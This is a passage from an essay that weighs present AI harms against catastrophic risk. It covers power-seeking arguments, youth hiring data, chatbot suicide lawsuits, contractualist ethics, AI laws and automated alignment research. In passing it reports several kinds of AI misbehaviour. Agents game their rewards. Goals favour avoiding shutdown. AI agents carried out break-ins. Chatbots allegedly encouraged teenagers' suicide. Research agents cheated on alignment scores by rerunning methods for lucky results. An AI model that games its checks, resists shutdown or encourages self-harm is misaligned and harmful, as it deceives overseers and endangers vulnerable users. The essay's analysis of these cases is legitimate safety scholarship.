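Those who fear catastrophe reply that AI may lack such scruples, because developers cannot specify exactly what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He expects systems to misunderstand their goals less as they become more capable and train on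 more varied material.

He also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who proved that in a certain model most possible goals favour keeping options open. In a simple case, an agent can either shut itself down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. If we assign three different values to these states at random, the best state is in the room two times out of three, so most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the best state is in Dreamland ten times out of twelve, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there.

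If a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour. Thorstad adds that developers do not pick goals at random. A man who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but a longer list of possible crimes does not make him more likely to commit one.

Someone who expects superintelligence next year could share all of these doubts, because none of them depends on AI being weak. The doubt about moral understanding even depends partly on AI being good at something. Thorstad's paper is therefore more useful for the argument from certainty than the *Noema* essay's passages about slow robots.

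The paper has limits, though. GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can give the right moral reasons, but not that it would act on them during a long task. The AI agents behind the break-ins of 2026 could presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong. Those break-ins were very far from an attempt to disempower humanity, so they don't refute Thorstad's point about how much power an agent would seek. But he shows at most that some arguments for catastrophe are incomplete, and an incomplete argument can have a true conclusion. He also considers only AI that seeks power for itself, and people might use AI to kill on a vast scale. A reader could accept everything he says and lower her estimate of the risk from 10% to 2%, which would still be far too high to ignore on Monton's or Buffon's grounds.

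### Whether present harms are certain

In 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, Richards and colleagues listed AI's impact on workers among several well-documented dangers that were "existing risks, not hypothetical ones". Economists now have more than three years of data to check the claim about workers.

The most detailed American evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The paper follows the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young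 workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where they mostly use it to help with their work. This is what one would expect if AI were responsible. The gap also kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which makes it harder to blame expensive borrowing.

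Other results give reasons to doubt that AI is the cause. At firms with records back to 2018, employment of young workers fell by 17.9 percentage points more in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9.1 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of workers with a college degree in each occupation, and to 8.0 points when they also allowed for interest rates and remote work. The margin of error around that last figure runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the true difference could be zero. Education might be a rival explanation, but it might also be how AI has its effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but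 the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

A study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, *Generative AI*, published with the Banque de France in October 2026, covered more than 1,500 occupations in France, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts ended too, and firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. When fewer people leave their jobs, firms have fewer places to fill, which hurts young people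 most because they are looking for a first job.

A more sceptical Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* finds little sign of a large effect from AI, but some hints that certain people are having more trouble finding work in the most exposed occupations.

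Remote work is one rival explanation. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that it weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. In the American data, allowing for remote work alone reduces the 17.9-point difference only to 15.2 points. But the effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate, because the jobs people can do from home are often the easiest to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out. Employers' own explanations do not resolve this, since firms sometimes use AI as a cover when they dismiss people for other reasons, according to economists at the French Treasury (DG Trésor). The Treasury also warns, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's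 total effect on employment.

The drop in hiring has been observed, and it harms graduates who cannot find work, whatever its cause. How much of the drop AI caused is still an inference. This matters to anyone deciding what to fund, because restricting AI would do little for graduates whose problem was remote work or a general slowdown in hiring.

Some present harms are much more certain. After a wrongful arrest based on face recognition, investigators can usually trace the mistake. The Dutch authorities' use of nationality to score families is also on record. An argument from certainty would therefore put such cases ahead of youth unemployment, although AI may be affecting far more people through the job market. Those who want to act on jobs anyway can reasonably say that the evidence is good enough and that waiting for proof would deprive a generation of its first jobs. But they cannot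 then dismiss catastrophic risk merely because it is unproven.

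## The argument from identifiable victims

According to the argument from identifiable victims, we owe more to people we can pick out, so present harms, which have such victims, should come before a catastrophe that has not yet hurt anyone. An *identified victim* is a particular person whom others know to be suffering a harm or about to suffer one. *Statistical victims* also suffer a harm, but nobody could have picked them out in advance. For example, AI may have kept some graduates from finding a first job, but nobody can say which ones.

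### The chatbot lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide. In 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that she alleged the platform was responsible for his death. Setzer had been struggling with his mental health and had been having sexualised conversations with a bot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports the allegation that this bot encouraged him to take his own life. Garcia argued for strict liability, which makes a company answer for harm from its product even if the company was not careless.

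Other families sued too, alleging that the app gave their children sexual content or encouraged self-harm or violence. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. That month the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed a complaint alleging that the app encourages suicide and psychological manipulation. In October the company filed for bankruptcy, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

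OpenAI faces similar claims. Fortune (2026) reports that the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, says ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", while OpenAI denies its products were responsible. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

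Much of this remains allegation. The established facts are that Sewell used the app and died, that the company announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its bots, and that it settled with his mother the following January. The settlement ended Garcia's case without a verdict, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. Companies sometimes settle cases they expect to win, to avoid the cost of a trial. The bankruptcy proves little about the deaths either, since Character.AI was also competing with much larger firms.

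If the families are right, Sewell is an identified victim now, but before he opened the app nobody could have picked him out from millions of other teenagers. His mother may have a claim to compensation as a matter of corrective justice. New spending on chatbot safety cannot save him, though it might save another teenager whom nobody can yet identify. AEI expects more lawsuits of this kind but cannot say which families will bring them. So most work to prevent present harms, such as setting age limits or testing a model before release, protects statistical victims, as work on catastrophic risk does.

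The argument applies more directly to someone in danger who is typing to a chatbot tonight. The company that runs the chatbot can read the conversation and knows which account it comes from. If identified victims have a special claim, she has one, and the company should help her before spending money on making next year's model safer.

### What people give to a named child

The most famous evidence that people treat identified victims differently comes from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's *Sympathy and callousness* (2006). They paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some participants read statistics about hunger affecting millions of people in Africa. Others saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read a short description of her. On average, people gave $1.17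 after reading the statistics and $2.83 after reading about Rokia.

Another group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave Rokia $1.36, and gave $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson made people treat the two appeals alike, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. In a later experiment with 165 people, those who had just done arithmetic problems gave Rokia $1.19, while those who had just answered questions about their feelings gave her $2.34. Which exercise people did made no significant difference to what they gave in response to the statistics.

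A photograph and a story identify a victim, but they also make her suffering vivid. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to separate the two effects. In one experiment, they asked for donations towards a house for a needy family, telling some people that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected". People gave more when told the family had already been selected, even though neither group learned anything about it.

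Later research has cast doubt on how large the effect is, or whether it exists. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered, which means identification could account for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in giving. The effect appeared most reliably when the appeal showed a photograph of one poor child. Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these studies and found signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones. After they corrected for this, the correlation fell to 0.002.

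Maier and colleagues also tried to reproduce the Rokia result. In the original experiment, identification accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations that the other experimental conditions left unexplained. Their estimate was zero, with a margin of error of up to 0.3%. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the attempt as failed. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several other recent experiments in which a child's picture affected people's emotions without making them more willing to donate.

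Even a large effect would not have justified putting identified victims first, because it would only have shown how people give. People also feel less sympathy for those from other countries or of another race, as Small and colleagues point out, but that does not make those lives worth less. Small and colleagues say only that people were inconsistent, not that they gave Rokia too much, and people could remove the inconsistency by giving more in response to the statistics.

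But the failed replications do not refute the argument either. Perhaps people should give more to identified victims than to statistical ones, even if they don't. And if photographs barely change what people give, it is harder to dismiss the argument as a product of emotional reactions to them. Either way, anyone who puts identified victims first has to explain why being identified matters.

### The rule of rescue

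In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term *rule of rescue* for the compulsion people feel to save a known person from imminent death, even when the same money would save more lives elsewhere. People will spend millions to dig out a trapped miner, but they often won't spend the same amount to strengthen the mine's tunnels, even if that would prevent five deaths over the next decade.

One defence of the rule, which has some appeal, is that leaving a person to die while he waits for help shows contempt for him, and that everyone is safer in a society that refuses to do it. But the five miners who die later because nobody strengthened the tunnels are treated no better, and their families may not be comforted that, when the company chose, nobody knew who would die. A miner choosing where to work might also prefer stronger tunnels to the promise of a rescue.

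The rule would in any case cover few AI harms, because it applies when a known person faces death soon and someone can still prevent it. It would cover the chatbot user in danger tonight but not an applicant whom a lending program turned down.

### Comparing complaints one at a time

*Contractualism*, whose best-known version comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a more general defence. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Each person objects only on her own behalf, and a hundred weak objections do not add up to a strong one.

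Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses an example to explain the appeal of not adding up small harms to different people. A runaway train is heading toward an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make all the passengers late. She should clearly stop it, however many passengers there are. If inconveniences added up, some number of delayed passengers would outweigh the man's life. But nobody would suffer that total, since each passenger is only a little late.

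Most choices involve risk, so contractualists have to decide what a person can complain about. In *ex post* contractualism, complaints depend on how the outcomes will be distributed, so whoever ends up dead has a strong one. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, developed the *ex ante* version, which is based on each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. On this view, the strength of a person's complaint is the size of the harm to her multiplied by how much a choice changes her chance of suffering it.

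A case much like one that Frick discusses shows how the two versions differ. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine will save them all, but each will lose the use of an arm. The other will leave 999 in every 1,000 children unharmed, but the remaining one will die. A loving parent might well choose the second vaccine for her child, and the ex ante view lets the government choose it for everyone, although about 1,000 children will die. Now suppose a blood test shows which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to protect. Each of them would be certain to die if the government chose it, which is far worse than losing the use of an arm, so the ex ante view requires the first vaccine. The second vaccine would leave the same number of children to die in both cases, and the only difference is that the government now knows which ones.

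The ex post view requires the first vaccine even without the blood test, because some child will die from the second. The same reasoning would seem to forbid air travel, since a plane will eventually fall on somebody who never flies. James describes the resulting dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Ex post complaints make most public policy hard to justify, while a fully ex ante theory may be hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

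Curran cites an objection by the philosopher Caspar Hare that also counts against the ex post view. A doctor treating one child would do whatever gave that child the best prospects. It would be strange if she had to give every child worse prospects merely because she was treating a million of them.

### One person against 80 million expected lives

Suppose a government can pay for a policy that cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe killing everyone from 10% to 9%. There are about 8 billion people, so the policy saves 80 million lives on average (8 billion × 0.01). The same money could instead save one person who would otherwise certainly die. If losing a life counts as 1, that person's complaint against the policy is 1. Each of the 8 billion has a complaint of only 0.01 against the rescue. Ex ante contractualists compare these complaints in pairs and never add them up, so on their view the government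 should save the one person.

The number of people at risk makes no difference to this result. With 80 billion people on Earth, the policy would save 800 million lives on average, and each person's complaint would still be 0.01. It also doesn't matter that the catastrophe might come soon or that AI is powerful. The policy could take priority over the rescue only if the catastrophe were nearly certain and the policy removed almost all of the risk.

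The victims of extinction are also identifiable today, because everyone alive would die, but nobody knows whether it will happen. So ex ante contractualism favours the one person because he faces a much larger risk, and his being identified matters only because it lets others see how large that risk is.

This has an awkward consequence for those who want to put present harms first. Suppose a safety rule for chatbots would reduce the annual risk of suicide among 20 million teenagers from two in 100,000 to one in 100,000. The rule would save 200 lives a year, though these figures are invented and favor the rule.

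| What the money buys | People helped | Reduction in each person's risk of death | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue of one person facing certain death | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9% | 8 billion | 0.01 | 80 million |
| Safety rule for chatbots | 20 million | 0.00001 | 200 |

A teenager loses an expected 0.00001 of a life without the chatbot rule and 0.01 without the policy on catastrophe, so her own complaint about catastrophe is a thousand times stronger. The theory that puts one doomed person before 80 million expected lives therefore also puts the catastrophe policy before the chatbot rule, and it would put that policy before many other measures that spread a small benefit over many people.

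The argument is stronger for people who are certain to suffer a serious harm short of death. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death means an average loss of 0.4 years, or nearly five months. If a month in prison is as bad as losing a month of life, a man imprisoned for a year because of a face-recognition error has a stronger complaint than anyone has about the extra percentage point of catastrophic risk. So ex ante contractualism can justify putting some present harms first, but only those that fall heavily on particular people.

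### Why many people reject the result

Letting 80 million people die to save one would be monstrous, and many people find it hard to see why this changes when 80 million is the average number of deaths expected. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, explains why someone might still hesitate by asking how anyone could justify moving money from malaria prevention to existential risk to a desperately poor person whose child may die as a result. Contractualists take the need for that justification seriously. But a government that chose to save the one person would also owe an explanation to everyone else, including other parents whose children it had left in more danger.

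The result also depends on timing. Before anybody knows who will need rescuing, each person has a one in 8 billion chance of being that person. Each would gain 0.01 from a general rule of preventing catastrophe, 80 million times as much as from a general rule of rescuing the one person. Everybody, including the person who later needs rescuing, would therefore have agreed in advance to prevent the catastrophe. On the ex ante view, the government should break that agreement once that person is identified.

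Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant facts about identity. An AI company might be able to search its records and learn which hundred users are about to come to serious harm. Every user has a small complaint until the company searches, at which point those hundred have very large ones. A company that wanted to avoid strong obligations would then have a reason not to search, which seems wrong for a theory about respecting individuals. A defender might add a duty to investigate, but she would have to justify it, since the unidentified users' separate complaints are too weak to support it.

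In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), Barbara Fried argues that many contractualist principles add up harms under another name. She argues that the others work only in "a handful of oddball cases" and would forbid everything if applied to normal activities, since almost anything one does imposes some risk on someone. She also points out that harm is rarely certain in advance, because even a gun aimed at someone's head might not go off when the trigger is pulled. If she is right, people with a complaint of exactly 1 are found mostly in philosophers' examples.

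Public health officials face a milder version of the same conflict. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed that many people at low risk can produce more deaths than a few at high risk. If 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of dying from a disease, about 100 will die, but if a million people each have a 0.1% chance, about 1,000 will. John (2014) argues in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that ex ante contractualism explains why many people want to help those most at risk first. But he concludes that it may not fit all our moral intuitions and could be only part of an ethics of risk. A contractualist who accepts this can give the doomed person's complaint great weight and still let 80 million expected lives outweigh it.

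### When small complaints can add up

Partly aggregative theories are meant to keep the verdict about the late train without the one about catastrophe. On these theories, smaller complaints add up only if they are strong enough to be *relevant* to the largest one. Ten people about to become paralysed from the neck down can together outweigh one person about to die, because paralysis is a very serious harm, but people with headaches cannot, however many there are.

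Curran borrows a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, under which a burden can be weighed against a stranger's death only if a person may refuse to bear it to save the stranger. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches do not count. Curran applies the same test to risk. Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road, and there is a very small chance that a car will kill him if he crosses. Most people think he must cross. Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death, like a headache, does not count against a certain death, however many people bear such a risk.

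On this view, treating patients takes priority over work on AI in Curran's main example. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. It would save 50 lives on average, 40 more than the treatment. But it would raise each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, which is far less than the risk Harry must take.

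Curran concludes that the ex post view, which looks at the people who would actually die, favours the treatment in both its versions, partly aggregative or not. It would favour the research if each citizen's risk were separate from the others', because about 50 people would then die for lack of the research. But a catastrophe kills everyone or no one. Arthur can be almost sure that nobody will die if he treats the patients, so he cannot tell them that he is letting them die for the sake of 50 others.

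The cut from 10% to 9% may give a different result. A climber on Everest takes roughly a 1% risk of death. If Harry had to take that risk to save one stranger, most people would admire him for doing it and few would blame him for refusing. The benefit to each person may therefore be large enough, by Curran's own test, for complaints of 0.01 to be relevant to a death. The number of people at risk would then matter, and 8 billion such complaints would easily outweigh the death.

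Curran anticipates a version of this objection and replies that the size of the original risk does not matter. She argues that interventions for the far future can usually change that risk only by a tiny amount, because people cannot control events thousands of years away with much certainty. This is a good reply to longtermists who rely on distant generations. It is much weaker against someone who fears that AI will kill people alive today within the next ten years, since a law passed next year would not have to influence events so far away.

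But most donors cannot lower anyone's risk by a percentage point. If a donation lowers it by one in a hundred million, each person's complaint is far too small to pass the test, and the donor should pay to treat a dying patient instead. Under a partly aggregative theory, it might therefore be right for a government to spend money on preventing catastrophe but wrong for each of a million donors to do so, even if their gifts would together reduce the risk by exactly the same amount.

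## The argument from tractability

According to the argument from tractability, a donor who cannot decide whose complaint is strongest should put present harms first, because her money would change most there. Engineers and regulators already know ways to make a lending program fairer or to keep children off a chatbot, and they can check afterwards whether a remedy worked. The agencies they build may also help with later dangers. But nobody can test a remedy for losing control of a superintelligence, because none exists. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars relied on this contrast. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) also relies on it and points out that work on present risks need not wait for a scientific advance.

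### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare problems by multiplying three ratios. *Importance* is the good that people do by solving one per cent of a problem. *Tractability* is the percentage of the problem they solve by increasing the resources devoted to it by one per cent. *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources, so it is high when little money is already going to the problem. The units cancel, which leaves the good done by an extra dollar:

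(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Suppose, using invented figures, that a foundation has $1 million to spend. Faulty medical software will kill 10,000 people unless someone fixes it, and the world already spends $100 million on the problem. AI also has a one in 8,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected loss of one million lives, and the world spends $50 million on preventing that. The software problem is 25 times as tractable as the AI risk.

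| | Medical software | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more spending | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 1% | 2% |
| Lives saved on average | 50 | 400 |

The foundation would save eight times as many lives by working on the much harder problem. The medical software would have to be 200 times as tractable as that problem for the foundation to save the same number of lives either way.

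A difference in tractability could outweigh even a very large difference in scale. If nobody has any idea how to make a catastrophe less likely, the tractability of that problem is zero, and so is the value of working on it, however many lives are at stake. The argument therefore requires that work on present harms succeeds fairly often and that work on catastrophic risk achieves almost nothing.

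### New York City's law on hiring software

Hiring software should be a good case for the argument, because regulators have measured discrimination in hiring for decades. In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies on such software must pay an independent auditor to check it every year for racial and sex bias, publish the results, and tell applicants that it uses the software.

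The auditors calculate *impact ratios*. If a program puts forward 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the program, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or restaurants.

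We cannot conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because it covers a program only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Two firms could therefore use the same program and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell which of them were right, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

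Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the programs on the market fall below that line. Several added that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A likely reason is that a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit, while the penalty for posting nothing is at most $1,500 a day. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

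The city's enforcement was also poor. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city waited for complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right agency. City officials found one problem in the 32 published audits they reviewed, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

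The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has more money and staff under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells employers to expect more aggressive enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring software and similar tools affect employees. Such a study would be much easier if the city had collected the audits in one place from the start.

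### Colorado, and the laws on catastrophic risk

Colorado passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but it never took effect. The legislature replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to software that influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that companies will have to tell people that they use such software. If a company turns someone down, it must describe in plain language what part the software played. She can ask how to correct wrong personal data, but she has no right to correct the score itself.

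PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as an improvement because it concentrates on the effects of AI systems instead of the technology. But companies may not feel much pressure at first, because the state's attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise was not binding and asked for at least another year.

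Laws against catastrophic risk have had a similar history. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 to stop the most powerful models from causing mass casualties or huge financial losses. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) observed that a model could be safe by that bill's standard and still discriminate, or meet the White House's 2022 guidelines on bias and auditing and still cause a disaster. The governor vetoed the bill, and a milder one, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.

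Two more states will follow at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but from 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large developers, which no other state had done, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

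Legislators have not found it much harder to write laws about catastrophic risk than about present harms, and in one respect it may be easier. Few companies have built the most capable models, and a revenue threshold leaves them little room to argue that they are exempt. If one of them fails to publish a framework, anyone can see that it is missing, whereas New York City cannot count the employers that its hiring law covers.

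Passing a law shows only that enough legislators agreed on a text. Colorado's 2024 law gave rejected applicants no right they could use. A developer might likewise publish an excellent safety framework and then ignore it, or follow it and find that it doesn't work.

Present harms do have one advantage here, because people can find out whether a law reduced them. Employers make thousands of hiring decisions every year, so a city that collected the figures could compare them before and after a law took effect. The same comparison wouldn't work for catastrophes. If a law halved the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise only from about 90% to 95%, so legislators could learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about whether the law had helped. They can count reports of smaller incidents, like the break-ins of 2026, but nobody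 knows how much risk of catastrophe a given number of break-ins indicates. No state could collect evidence about SB 53 as good as the evidence New York City could have collected, but didn't, about its hiring law.

### Research on failures that people can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, all measurable with existing tests. Some, such as social bias, privacy violations and invented facts, mainly cause present harms, while others, such as deception and seeking power, matter more to people who fear a catastrophe.

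For each kind of behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to retrain a small open model, trying them out and sharing the results. They scored a method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model's honesty from 40% of cases to 70% closed half the gap. If a method failed to improve the result on even one of several tests, its overall score was zero.

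Chen and colleagues also kept one test for each behaviour hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method improved the model's result on the hidden test in all ten cases, and the methods they selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, the model Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours retraining an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The retrained version scored 65% on a broad safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training.

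The agents also outperformed experienced researchers. Twenty-eight researchers contributed ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the humans closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

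These results count against the idea that only work on present harms makes measurable progress. This method could be applied to deception as readily as to social bias, because both had tests that an agent could run hundreds of times. Funders who want tractable problems should therefore ask whether a problem has a good test, and some present harms don't have one. For example, economists still cannot say how much of the fall in hiring of young people is due to AI.

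But a better test result may not mean a safer system. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and found significant shortcomings. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three similar projects, found that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated or misunderstood the point of the task. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to get a lucky score. A small model that lies less on a test may still lie during a long task if it has something to gain.

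Much research on catastrophic risk has no test, so someone has to judge which projects are worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well AI models do this. They asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals, picked 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal, and asked models to identify it. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree 77% of the time. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test on newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and two scored near chance and one below it.

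The experts found it hard too. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals with each other. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. The 77% figure comes from pairs chosen because the researchers felt strongly about them, so it probably overstates how well experts agree on safety research in general.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why this could be dangerous. If neither people nor AI agents can recognise a mistake in a certain kind of research, doing more of that research may not reveal it. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies may all seem to confirm that a system is safe because they share one error. Developers could then release a dangerous system in good faith, even if no agent had tried to deceive them. The paper adds that human research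 contains such errors too.

This makes the tractability of catastrophic risk very hard to quantify. Chen and colleagues can report what percentage of the gap on a deception test their agents closed, but nobody knows what percentage of the whole problem that represents. It might be 5%, or close to nothing if nobody has learned to test for the failures that matter most. Still, the figure would have to be extremely low before tractability alone could justify ignoring a problem with such high stakes.

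### Problems that people can only solve in advance

Those who put catastrophic risk first can also reply that the order of work matters. People can repair a biased program next year, although they cannot undo what it does in the meantime. They could not repair anything after extinction or regain control after losing it permanently, so it may make sense to start with the harder problem.

Suppose a foundation can pay for one project this year and another next year. Repairing a hospital's software would save 100 lives a year from the moment the foundation pays for it. Research on a new AI system would save 150 lives on average, but only if the foundation pays for it before the system launches at the end of this year. Paying for the research first would save an average of 250 lives over the two years, 150 through the research and 100 through the repair in the second year. Paying for the repair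 first would save only 200, because the research would then come too late, even though the repair would save more lives over two years than the research would.

The foundation should compare how many deaths would result from delaying each project. Delaying the repair would lead to 100 deaths and delaying the research would lead to 150, so the research should come first. The same comparison can favour present harms. If the software spread to more hospitals while the foundation waited, so that a year's delay to the repair led to 200 deaths, the repair should come first. Buolamwini's worry about "generational scars" is partly a worry about delay, so the foundation should treat it the same way as a deadline for AI safety.

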